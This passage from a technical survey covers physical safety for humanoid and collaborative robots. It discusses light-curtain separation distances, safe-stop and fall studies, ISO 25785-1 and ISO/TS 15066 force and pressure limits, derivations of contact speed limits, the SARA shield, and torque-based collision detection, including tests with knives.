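That is a lot in a cell of 3 by 1.5 meters, so either the curtain has to stand well outside the cell or the robot has to keep to the far end.

The balance controller and the phase of the step determine most of this distance. With both feet on the floor, the robot has a broad base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to put that foot down where it will absorb the robot's momentum before it can hold still. The fastest stop in the table, 0.3 seconds, would need only about 0.8 meters, but a person can break the beam at any point in the step, so the installer has to use the slowest case. Braking harder does not solve this, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over.

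The formula also assumes that the hazard stays put, and this one can walk toward the curtain. The two speeds then add up. The following distances use the same 30-millimeter curtain and a robot speed of 0.5 meters per second, chosen for illustration:

| Situation | Closing speed | Response time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot not approaching, normal wireless delay | 1.6 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.89 m |
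| Robot not approaching, wireless message delayed to its limit | 1.6 m/s | 1.27 s | 2.16 m |
| Robot approaching, normal delay | 2.1 m/s | 1.1 s | 2.44 m |
| Robot approaching, message delayed to its limit | 2.1 m/s | 1.27 s | 2.80 m |

Ding and colleagues limit the last two rows by restricting where and how fast the robot may walk. These restrictions work only if the walking software keeps the robot within them, which again depends on the part of the system that nobody can certify.

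### When a stop ends in a collision or a fall

Even a perfectly placed curtain works only if the robot can stop safely from whatever it is doing. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this for a G1 that picked up objects from a conveyor and carried them to another place. Three of them also worked on the Siemens study. The researchers took thousands of moments from simulated runs, triggered a stop at each one, and recorded whether the robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything.

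At about 29 percent of the moments, the robot could not stop safely. In most of these the feet were already still, but an arm struck something on its way back to the standing pose. The stopping program had no information about the surroundings, so it could swing an arm into the conveyor, or presumably into the person whose arrival had caused the stop. Nearly all the danger came while the robot was picking up or putting down an object.

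On a floor with unusually high friction, the share of unsafe moments rose to about 37 percent, because a hard stop tips the robot forward when its feet cannot slip a little.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to continuously estimate whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop before entering a dangerous phase. On the real robot, it recognized 94 percent of the unstoppable moments but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting recognized more than 99 percent of the unstoppable moments and wrongly flagged 38 percent of the safe ones. They argue that this level of detection meets the requirements of safety integrity level 2, a grade in a parallel rating scheme roughly equal to performance level d. Ding and colleagues argue that such a monitor cannot provide a certifiable argument by itself, and they have the better case, because a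 detection rate on simulated moments from one task does not measure the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) looks at balance rather than collisions. The team trained a stopping program for the G1 and tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, and it succeeded in 96.4 percent of them. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds under 2 meters per second and fell sharply somewhere between 2 and 3, so walking slowly is a simple and effective precaution.

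Their robot attempts the stop only if two learned estimators have both predicted success for the last five control steps, about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement like shock absorbers while the robot goes down. In one set of 16,161 simulated stops, a robot that always tried to stand fell 797 times. The estimators correctly rejected 766 of these failed attempts and missed 31, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every rejection ends in a fall, the robot falls 2,288 times instead of 797. This is worthwhile only if a damped fall does much less harm than a failed stop, and Long and colleagues leave the design of a gentler fall to others.

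The physical robot failed in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest of five test movements and in 5 of 90 attempts at the three easiest. The researchers had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred these failures from the output of the estimators they were testing.

A light curtain cannot contain a falling robot. A person waiting just outside the beams could be hit by a robot that topples toward them, even if every certified component has worked.

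### Sitting down, leaning on something, weighing less

One way around the gap is to end the stop in a posture that needs no balance. A robot that has sat or knelt down can lose power without falling far, so switching it off is safe again. Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and says the robot responds to people by avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position". The public evidence is thin. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. The curtain formula would still apply, with T including the time needed to sit down, and the robot would still have to balance on the way down.

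This approach also makes protection depend on recognition again. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive explains that the robot must recognize that it is facing a human, "not a stone pillar", before it takes protective action, whereas the light curtain stops the robot for either. But a robot with its own detector can leave the cell, which is what Agility's customers want. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer says it would be impractical to surround each of 150 warehouse robots with plexiglass walls.

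Support could come from a wheeled base or from something the robot leans on. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier around people than similar machines on wheels. But a wheeled base can't handle steps or rough ground, and it helps only if it is wide enough to keep the robot upright without power. Some wheeled robots balance actively, so they have the same problem as legged ones.

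A lighter robot would do less harm in any fall, because the energy of a fall is proportional to weight. Commercial humanoids, however, are getting heavier. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 meters tall, according to *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. An earlier Digit weighed about 65 kilograms. If the new model's center of mass drops 0.9 meters in a fall, the fall releases about 1,100 joules, as much as a 50-kilogram sack of cement dropped from 2.3 meters. The heavier model can also carry more, so a factory may well prefer it. The stopping studies by Ding, Sun and Long did not compare robots of different weights or test external supports.

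### The standard under development

No published safety standard covers a robot like this in a factory. According to the original proposal for such a standard, circulated by the British manufacturing association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

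The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from ISS, the Serbian standards body. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation. It must still pass a wider vote and get final approval before publication. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it in Europe. Agility's staff help write the standard and a related American technical report.

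The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so the definition itself includes the fail-passive gap. A separate second part will cover integrating such robots into a workplace, and questions such as where to put a light curtain would belong there.

Other recent standards deal mostly with performance. In *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, Jin (2026) reports on an international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and set minimum requirements for abilities such as grasping. They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, according to the Beijing Daily interview *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (北京日报, 2026). Such a limit shortens the distance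 the robot covers before it stops, but does not make the stop more reliable.

ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For a balancing robot in a home, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482.

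## Limiting the force of contact: from pain tests to robot speed limits

FreeMove and the light curtain are designed to stop the robot before anyone can touch it, which requires space. Someone who shares a workbench with a robot arm is nearly always closer than the protective separation distance. For such jobs, the standards allow power and force limiting (PFL), in which the robot may touch people while it moves as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays under a limit.

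A robot that slows down only after it detects contact reacts too late to meet that limit. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck volunteers on the upper arm and thigh with a pendulum, and the force peaked on average 29 to 41 milliseconds after contact began. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, report that their robot arm took up to 100 milliseconds to react to contact, which they describe as typical of recent methods. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, so PFL works largely by limiting speed.

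### Pressing until it hurts

The limit on contact force is based on when people begin to feel pain. For *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They used an algometer, a device that presses a small block against the skin with slowly rising force until the volunteer reports that the pressure has become slightly painful. The block was a 14-millimeter aluminum square with rounded edges, and a film on its face measured how the pressure was distributed. The project aimed to create a "pain threshold cadaster", a register of how much force and pressure each part of the body tolerates, according to *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the project page of the German accident insurers' association (DGUV).

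The register went into ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification's pressure limits come from the Mainz register, while its force limits for blunt contact come from older literature and are provisional. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 repeats both sets unchanged in an annex.

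The pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds. A person's threshold is the pressure at which pain begins, so three in four people already feel slight pain at the limit. The specification allows this because slight pain normally comes well before injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain.

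Slow pressing imitates quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pushing. In transient contact, the body part can recoil from the impact, and the specification defines such contact as lasting less than half a second. Tissue tolerates more force when the load is brief, so the specification doubles the limits for transient contact everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face.

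### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can regulate speed directly, but the force of a collision depends on what the robot hits. The specification relates speed to force with a model of two masses and a spring, which *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives step by step. The first mass, m_R, is the robot's effective mass, meaning its inertia at the contact point in the direction of motion. The second, m_H, is the body part, which is initially at rest. The tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

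The robot arrives at speed v. The spring compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away, until both move at the same speed v\*. At that moment the compression is greatest and so is the force. Momentum is the same as before, so

m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v\*, and v\* = v × m_R / (m_R + m_H).

The energy in the spring is the kinetic energy that has disappeared, the robot's energy before contact minus that of the two masses moving together:

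½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v\*² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses, and when one of them is much lighter than the other, μ is close to the lighter one. A spring under force F stores F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal at the largest permitted force gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μ × k).

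The specification and some earlier papers justify this result by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at maximum compression and whether the bodies then separate does not affect that peak.

For example, the upper arm has a transient force limit of 300 newtons and an energy limit of 1.5 joules, which gives a stiffness of k = 300² / (2 × 1.5) = 30,000 newtons per meter. At the limit, the modeled arm compresses by one centimeter.

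### A chest and a hand

Zanella and colleagues calculate an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, when it carries nothing. They use the specification's rule of thumb, the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. Thumm and colleagues list the standard's energy limits as 1.6 joules for the chest and 0.49 joules for the hand. The kinetic energy ½ μ v², where μ is the effective mass and v is the speed, may not exceed the energy limit E, so the speed limit is √(2E / μ).

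For the chest, count the torso as 40 kilograms. Then μ = 5.5 × 40 / 45.5 = 4.84 kilograms, and

v_max = √(2 × 1.6 / 4.84) = 0.81 meters per second.

The torso's exact mass matters little. If it were infinitely heavy, the limit would only fall to 0.76.

For the hand, the standard gives an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. Then μ = 5.5 × 0.6 / 6.1 = 0.54 kilograms, and

v_max = √(2 × 0.49 / 0.54) = 1.35 meters per second.

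The robot is allowed to hit a hand faster than a chest, even though the hand can absorb less than a third as much energy, because the impact pushes the hand aside before its tissue absorbs much. At 1.35 meters per second, the robot has about 5 joules of kinetic energy, and only a tenth of that goes into compressing the hand.

A robot can trap a hand that is lying on a table. The trapped hand can't move away, so the model treats m_H as infinite, and μ equals the robot's whole effective mass instead of about a tenth of it. The quasi-static force limit is also half the transient one, so the energy limit drops to a quarter, about 0.12 joules. The speed limit becomes √(2 × 0.1225 / 5.5) = 0.21 meters per second, less than a sixth of the limit for a free hand.

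Zanella and colleagues find that, for quasi-static contact, the standard halves the permitted force but still uses a model in which the body part can recoil. For the hand in this example, that would allow a speed of 0.67 meters per second, about three times the limit for a hand that cannot move. They find the largest discrepancies at the neck, arms and hands, and a hand is the part most likely to be between a robot and a workpiece.

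A heavier robot lowers all of these limits, but by very different amounts:

| Robot's effective mass | Chest | Free hand | Trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 kg | 0.81 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 8.5 kg (the same arm holding 3 kg) | 0.68 m/s | 1.32 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.49 m/s | 1.30 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot's mass has little effect on the force of contact. The mass has a large effect when the robot hits the chest or a trapped hand, so an arm that picks up a heavy object has to slow down.

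These numbers also depend on how one reads the standard. Using the same constant robot mass, Zanella and colleagues get a speed limit of about 2.0 meters per second for a free hand. That corresponds to an energy limit of about 1.1 joules, more than twice the tabulated 0.49. Their speed limit falls by the same factor of just over six when the hand is trapped.

### The masses are estimates

Both masses in the model are effective masses, which can't be found by weighing. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification gives it an effective mass of 2 because some of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 10 kilograms but counts as 75, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away.

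The robot's effective mass changes as it moves. A door behaves in a similar way: it swings easily when someone pushes at the handle, feels heavy near the hinge, and does not move at all when someone pushes its edge straight toward the hinge. For a robot arm, the effective mass at a contact point in direction u is

m(u) = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u).

M is the inertia matrix of the arm's joints in their current position, and J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The product J M⁻¹ Jᵀ describes how readily that point accelerates when pushed, and the reciprocal of its value in the direction of the push is the mass a person would feel.

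Zanella and colleagues calculated the Panda's effective mass at points 5 centimeters apart throughout its workspace, in 20 directions each. The true effective mass was usually lower than the rule of thumb, so the rule was mostly too cautious. The average speed it permitted was 57 percent of the more exact figure for contact with a chest and 90 percent for a hand. But in positions where the true mass is higher, the rule allows too high a speed. To use the exact formula, the controller needs to know the direction of a contact before it happens.

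### What later volunteers felt

Behrens and colleagues tested the limits on 112 people at 28 points on the body, using both slow pressing and impacts. For the impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms swung against the volunteer a little faster each time, up to 1.25 meters per second, until the volunteer said it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles just before the impact. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, and the team proposes neck limits 1.2 times those of the temple.

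Doubling the force limit for transient contact is roughly right on average. For blunt shapes, people tolerated an average of 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in slow pressing, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. At the deltoid, the muscle at the top of the arm, the 75th percentile of tolerated force was 97 newtons in slow pressing and only 115 in an impact. Doubling the limit therefore allows too much force at the deltoid, while the finger pads can tolerate more than double.

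The pressure values from Mainz held up less well. Behrens and colleagues had eleven people repeat the slow pressing with an identical block, and the Mainz values for the 90th percentile averaged nearly three times theirs. The gap was largest at the abdomen, where Mainz reported 335 newtons per square centimeter. Behrens and colleagues argue that soft tissue spreads the load, so this pressure should have required about 335 newtons of force, but the Mainz team recorded only 36. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men and got results much closer to those of the repeat tests. Eleven people are a small control group, but the mismatch between force and pressure in the Mainz data does not depend on them. Where the pressure limit determines the permitted speed, that speed would be too high in the same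 proportion.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of shape. Their pendulum weighed 13 kilograms and carried either a wedge with an edge rounded to a radius of 5 millimeters or a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimeters. They did not strap down the arm or leg, so it could move back as it would in a factory. All 37 volunteers were men between 19 and 32. The following table compares the 75th percentiles with the force limits in ISO/TS 15066:

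| Source and shape | Upper arm | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066, transient contact | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder | 272 N | 311 N |
| Han and colleagues, wedge | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues, foam disk 30 mm wide | 115 N | 204 N |

The standard's limit is the highest figure in each column. The permitted speed is proportional to the force, so replacing the upper arm's 300 newtons with the wedge's 168 would reduce the speed to 56 percent of its current value, and using the foam disk's 115 would reduce it to 38 percent. Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the volunteers, since Behrens and colleagues included women, and from the straps they used to hold the body part in place.

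These results do not show that a robot at the standard's limit would injure people. If bruising begins at three times the force of first pain, the lowest figure for the upper arm, 115 newtons, would put bruising at around 345, above the limit of 300. The margin is thin, and Behrens and colleagues note that only one pilot study had measured the onset of injury in several people. Choosing a different percentile would also change the limit. With the wedge on the upper arm, a quarter of the men felt pain by 122 newtons, half by 143 and three quarters by 168.

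### Contact area

Shape matters because it changes the contact area A. The permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by A, and Zanella and colleagues conclude that the permitted speed is proportional to the area. If pressure is the binding limit, a tool that touches the chest with half the area has to move at half the speed, so 0.81 meters per second becomes 0.41.

This rule works well from very small to medium areas and then fails. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed square blocks 7, 14 and 24 millimeters wide against the arms and hands of eleven men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the small block and at 64 with the medium one, which has four times the area. With the large block it began at 32 newtons, far below the about 187 expected if force kept rising in proportion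 to area. The medium block required the most force to cause pain at all six places they tested.

Lucas and colleagues leave the cause to further studies. Numbing the skin raised the threshold for the small and large blocks but not for the medium one, so different nerves may be responsible at different sizes. The study tested only a few men, and their thresholds varied widely. Still, the result is a reason not to raise a robot's speed just because it has a larger, flatter tool.

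### How class-agnostic a speed cap is

Once someone has set the speed limit, PFL does not need to recognize anything. The limit applies whether the robot is about to touch an elbow, a coat or the folded pushchair, even in the dark. PFL shares no camera with the learned controller, and of the layers considered so far, its failures depend least on recognition failures.

Recognition comes in earlier, when an engineer sets the speed limit. The formula depends on the body region, because the energy limit is 0.11 joules for a face and 1.6 for a chest. It also depends on whether the body part could be trapped, the shape of whatever will make contact, and the mass of whatever the robot is carrying. The engineer answers these questions once for every later encounter. This is presumably why the 2025 standard no longer treats any robot as collaborative in itself. According to Zanella and colleagues,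 only an application, meaning a particular robot with its tool and its task, can now count as collaborative.

An engineer who does not know what the robot will touch has to assume the worst case, a face that cannot move back. For the Panda, Zanella and colleagues put the speed limit for this case at 0.10 meters per second. Their average limit for a chest that is free to move back, using the exact effective mass, is 1.55 meters per second. Knowing that the robot would touch only a free chest would cut the time to move its hand one meter from ten seconds to less than one.

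ISO 10218-2 also contains a simpler rule, a reduced-speed mode in which any contact counts as safe if the robot stays below 0.25 meters per second. Thumm and colleagues dispute this assumption for heavy robots and sharp tools. At that speed, an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms has 0.17 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than the limit for a face pressed against a wall and about nine times the 0.02 joules they allow for an edged tool on a trapped hand. With such a tool, the same robot would have to stay below 9 centimeters per second.

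The cap fails without warning if the robot picks up something the engineer did not consider. A robot that was safe with an empty gripper keeps the same speed limit when it grasps a kitchen knife, unless the safety layer receives a signal that the contact shape has changed. The limits are also based on healthy adults of working age, so any protection they give a kitten or a wine glass is incidental.

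The speed in the formula is the closing speed, and the robot controls only its own part of it. With the masses in the chest example, if someone walks into a motionless arm at 1.6 meters per second, the collision energy is about 6 joules, nearly four times the limit.

### A shield that slows down only when it must

A robot that always keeps to its contact speed limit is needlessly slow when nobody is near, but one that stops whenever someone is nearby can't share a workbench. Thumm and colleagues combine PFL with speed and separation monitoring in a filter called SARA shield. It runs beneath an autonomous controller, possibly a learned one, and checks each movement without using any information about how the controller chose it.

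In each control cycle, the shield plans the next small step toward the controller's goal, followed by a complete braking maneuver. Like FreeMove, it then forecasts where the robot and the person could be until the robot has stopped, but separately for each part of the robot and of the person's body. If the two forecasts do not overlap, no contact is possible and the robot continues at full speed.

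If they overlap, the shield checks whether the contact could trap the person. A trap is possible only if the body part can reach a fixed surface, such as the table, or a second part of the robot, the gap is narrower than the body part, and some point on the robot is moving toward the surface. If any condition fails, the person can recoil and the shield applies the limits for free contact. Otherwise it applies the stricter limits for trapped contact. It treats body parts that could touch, such as two hands on the same table, as one thicker part, because together they might fill a gap that neither would fill alone.

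Finally, the shield compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit. If the whole plan passes, the robot takes the step. If any part fails, the robot carries out the braking maneuver from the last plan that passed. Because the robot starts at rest, it always has a checked maneuver available.

To measure the cost, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, including stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far the robot would have traveled under each method, as a share of its progress with no safety layer. These are the results with sharp tools:

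| Method | Progress | What the method must know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% | Whether someone is near |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | Nothing |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59% | Where each body part is |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if any body part is within 0.73 m | 65% | Whether someone is near |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as a trap | 82% | Where each body part is, and which part it is |
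| SARA shield | 93% | The same, and whether surroundings could trap it |

Knowledge about the person lets the robot move faster. In a test with a real arm and people working beside it, the shield reached 94 percent, while stopping at the last moment reached 56 percent.

The results for sharp tools depend on two kinds of limit. For blunt contact, the shield uses the standard's figures, which are based on pain. For sharp contact, it uses studies of skin damage and assumes that human skin behaves like the skin of a dew claw. It therefore lets a wedge strike a free hand with 2.0 joules but limits a blunt surface to 0.49. The wedge's limit is higher because it is meant to prevent injury but not pain.

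The shield also protects a trapped hand less than Zanella and colleagues' calculation would. It allows a blunt tool the same 0.49 joules whether the hand is free or trapped, because it deals only with the first impact. With 5.5 kilograms of effective mass, the tool can hit a trapped hand at up to 0.42 meters per second, twice the earlier figure. Thumm and colleagues rely on a separate reaction after contact to release the hand and stop the squeezing.

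The guarantee holds only if the shield receives the position of every body part within a known error and delay. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system supplied these positions. The shield also assumes body dimensions up to the 95th percentile, so someone has to inform the system if a larger person works there. If the tracker misidentified a face as a chest, the shield would permit nearly fifteen times the proper energy. If the tracker missed a second person entirely, the shield would treat that person's space as empty, as the motion planner in the hallway did with the pushchair.

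The shield also relies on a list of fixed surfaces to detect where a person could be trapped. If somebody leaves a heavy toolbox on the table after the list is complete, the shield treats a hand between the robot and the toolbox as free to recoil. An occupancy map records occupied space without classifying it, so it would include the toolbox. A class-agnostic sensor could therefore fix this gap in a method that otherwise depends on recognizing people. The map would have to be current, and it would have to leave out the person's own body, because otherwise every hand would appear to be touching an obstacle.

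Thumm and colleagues checked the limits by having the robot strike a certified force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts, five times each. No measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the result confirms the calculation from energy to force but does not test the tracking.

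## Feeling a collision: torque-sensing arms and sensitive skins

A speed cap limits the first impact but not the force applied afterward. When something holds back an arm that is following a planned path, the controller raises the motor torque to catch up. A robot that traps a hand at a permitted speed can therefore keep squeezing it, which is why Thumm and colleagues needed a separate reaction to release the hand. That reaction depends on detecting the contact, which an arm can do with sensors in its own joints.

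*Collision Detection and Safe Reaction with the DLR-III Lightweight Manipulator Arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006) described such a method for a research arm built by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The arm weighs 14 kilograms, reaches 1.1 meters and has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints. The method later went into KUKA's LBR arms and the Franka Emika arm, the make used in the earlier speed calculations.

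### Comparing predicted and measured momentum

If a shopping cart gains less speed than the push should produce, something else must be acting on it. The momentum observer uses the same principle at every joint of the arm. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) gives the full derivation, which is easiest to follow for a single joint.

A joint with inertia I turning at speed ω has momentum p = I × ω. The torques on the joint change that momentum at the rate

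p' = τₘ − β + τₑₓₜ.

Here τₘ is the torque that drives the joint, β collects gravity and the effects of the arm's own motion, and τₑₓₜ is the torque from anything touching the arm. The software can measure τₘ and calculate β, but it has no direct measurement of τₑₓₜ. It keeps a running prediction of the momentum, p̂, which changes at the rate

p̂' = τₘ − β + r,

where r is its current estimate of the external torque. That estimate, called the residual, is the gap between measured and predicted momentum multiplied by a gain K:

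r = K × (p − p̂).

Differentiating this and putting in the two rates cancels τₘ and β, which leaves

r' = K × (τₑₓₜ − r).

The residual therefore closes about 63 percent of its remaining gap to the true external torque every 1/K seconds. For the DLR arm, K was between 25 and 75 per second in practice, so 1/K was 13 to 40 milliseconds.

The calculation needs only torques, positions and speeds. A more direct method computes the external torque from the joint's acceleration, but it requires differentiating the position readings twice, which amplifies their noise. Tracking energy is simpler, but it fails when the arm is still or when the force acts at right angles to the motion. In one of Haddadin and colleagues' experiments, it missed a strong push on a stationary arm.

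The observer also doesn't depend on how the controller chose the motion, so it can run beneath a VLA as easily as beneath a fixed program. It can't tell what kind of thing touched the arm, but it helps locate the contact, because a force on the arm's fourth segment cannot twist the joints beyond it. If the residual is large at joint 4 and near zero at joints 5 to 7, the contact is on the fourth segment.

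Locating the contact more precisely takes more measurements. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-jointed leg moving in a plane. A contact has three unknowns (two components of force and a position along the leg), but the joint sensors give only two readings.

### Choosing the threshold

Friction, sensor noise and errors in the model of the arm produce a residual even in free motion, so a nonzero residual alone doesn't establish contact. Haddadin and colleagues therefore run the arm for a long time without contact, record the largest residual at each joint, add a margin, and use the sum as the threshold. This limits false alarms, but the detector may miss light contacts and register soft ones late.

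In one experiment, the thresholds were 5 percent of each joint's maximum torque, which is 4 newton-meters at the elbow. A force acting 0.4 meters from the elbow must then exceed 10 newtons to trigger the alarm, however long the contact lasts. With K at 50 per second, a steady force of 20 newtons would trigger it after 14 milliseconds, and 12 newtons after 36 milliseconds.

Raising K speeds up detection but lets through more noise, which requires a higher threshold. Filtering out slow changes in the residual eases this trade-off, because modeling errors vary more slowly than the signal from a hard impact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) halved their thresholds this way in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, but the filtered signal does not detect a slow squeeze, so the robot must also monitor an unfiltered one. Adding sensors also helps. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of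 Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) uses inertial sensors on a parallel robot, in which several arms move one platform.

### The first 20 milliseconds

Suppose the robot arm presses someone's upper arm against a wall. The following figures assume the elbow threshold of 4 newton-meters, a contact 0.4 meters from the joint, a K of 50 per second, the tissue stiffness of 30,000 newtons per meter derived earlier, an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, and a delay of 5 milliseconds. When the DLR arm struck a crash-test dummy's head at 2 meters per second, its torque estimate lagged the contact force by about 5 milliseconds because the arm's joints and segments flex.

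| Speed at contact | Time to detection | Travel by then | Force by then | Peak force from the arm's momentum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 13 ms | 2.8 mm | 83 N | 102 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 4.7 mm | 141 N | 203 N |
| 1.0 m/s | 9 ms | 8.2 mm | 245 N | 406 N |

The last column shows what happens if the motors stop pushing but do not brake. In this model the force peaks 21 milliseconds after contact at any speed, so the robot has only 8 to 12 milliseconds after detection to lower the peak. For comparison, in another of the 2017 experiments, a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, and the arm took about 200 milliseconds to come to rest.

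Detection matters more after the peak. If the motors keep pushing, the elbow joint alone can sustain 80 newton-meters, or 200 newtons at this distance, for as long as the power is on. The speed cap is still necessary because, even with perfect detection, a collision at half a meter per second would exceed the standard's 150-newton limit for a trapped upper arm.

The 2008 experiments on people showed the same pattern. The volunteer stood relaxed and could not see the robot coming. In chest impacts at 0.7 meters per second, the robot detected the contact after about 14 milliseconds. The force stayed below about 75 newtons and fell to zero within a tenth of a second. Without the robot's reaction, it would have exceeded 150 newtons, the value given in the edition of ISO 10218 then in force. The chest is heavy and soft, so the contact lasts long enough for the robot to act.

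In impacts with an outstretched arm at 1.5 meters per second, detection did not change the first force peak, although it did bring the force to zero afterward. Impacts with the head are even shorter, lasting 4 to 10 milliseconds, and Haddadin and colleagues concluded that even perfect detection could not reduce the injury measures for a hard blow to the head.

A light arm may be able to hit a person without seriously injuring them. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, discusses earlier simulations in which a free blunt impact with the DLR arm at 1 meter per second caused no significant injury by the measures used in car-crash testing. Those measures come from research on serious injury, and a blow can hurt long before it registers on them. The result also depends on the arm's low weight and on the person being free to move back.

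### Stop, go limp or retreat

Once the arm has detected a contact, it can respond in several ways. Haddadin and colleagues compared five by driving the arm at 0.4 meters per second into a spring-mounted sled that roughly imitated a human arm:

| Reaction | What the robot does | Result on the sled |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues along its path | Keeps pressing |
| Stop | Holds the position where it detected the contact | Moves at most 10–12 mm farther, loses contact, and the sled swings back into it |
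| Go limp | Only cancels its own weight, so anyone can push it away | Pushes the sled farther, but gently, and the force fades within 0.4 s |
| Go limp with reduced inertia | The same, with the motors making the arm feel lighter | Hardly differs from going limp |
| Retreat | Moves away from the force | Withdraws fastest in the first 0.2 s, but the sled swings back into it |

None of the reactions reduced the first peak, which was over in less than 25 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues recommend retreating first and then going limp, to combine a quick withdrawal with a soft arm.

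Factory robots usually stop after a collision, which is a poor choice when a person is trapped. An arm that holds its position keeps the person's hand pinned, and the person may be unable to push the arm away. Retreating is also hazardous, because the robot may move into space it has not checked. A robot with an occupancy map could check that space first. Without a map, going limp is the more cautious choice for an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid carrying a person's weight on a limp arm might lose its balance, which is also a risk when stopping a legged robot.

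### Knives and scalpels

Researchers first studied robot collisions with blunt surfaces, but a household robot will pick up knives. In *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues tested sharp tools on biological tissue, which they believed nobody in robotics had done before. They extended the work in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011), fitting the DLR arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver.

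In the first test, the arm moved the kitchen knife at 0.25 meters per second toward a point 8 centimeters inside a block of silicone. The arm did not react to contact, so the knife went in 35 millimeters and the force reached 220 newtons. If the force rose steadily with depth, pushing the knife in took about 3.9 joules. At that speed, the whole arm would have had at most 0.44 joules of kinetic energy, so the motors must have supplied most of the energy.

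This makes detection more useful against a knife than against a blunt blow to the head. A knife moving at 0.25 meters per second advances only 3.5 millimeters in 14 milliseconds, and if the arm reacts then, the motors stop driving the blade deeper. The researchers moved on to a pig's leg and finally to a human arm, which Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports was Haddadin's own. RobAid's *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea* reports that detection made the cuts shallower and in a few cases kept the tool from penetrating at all.

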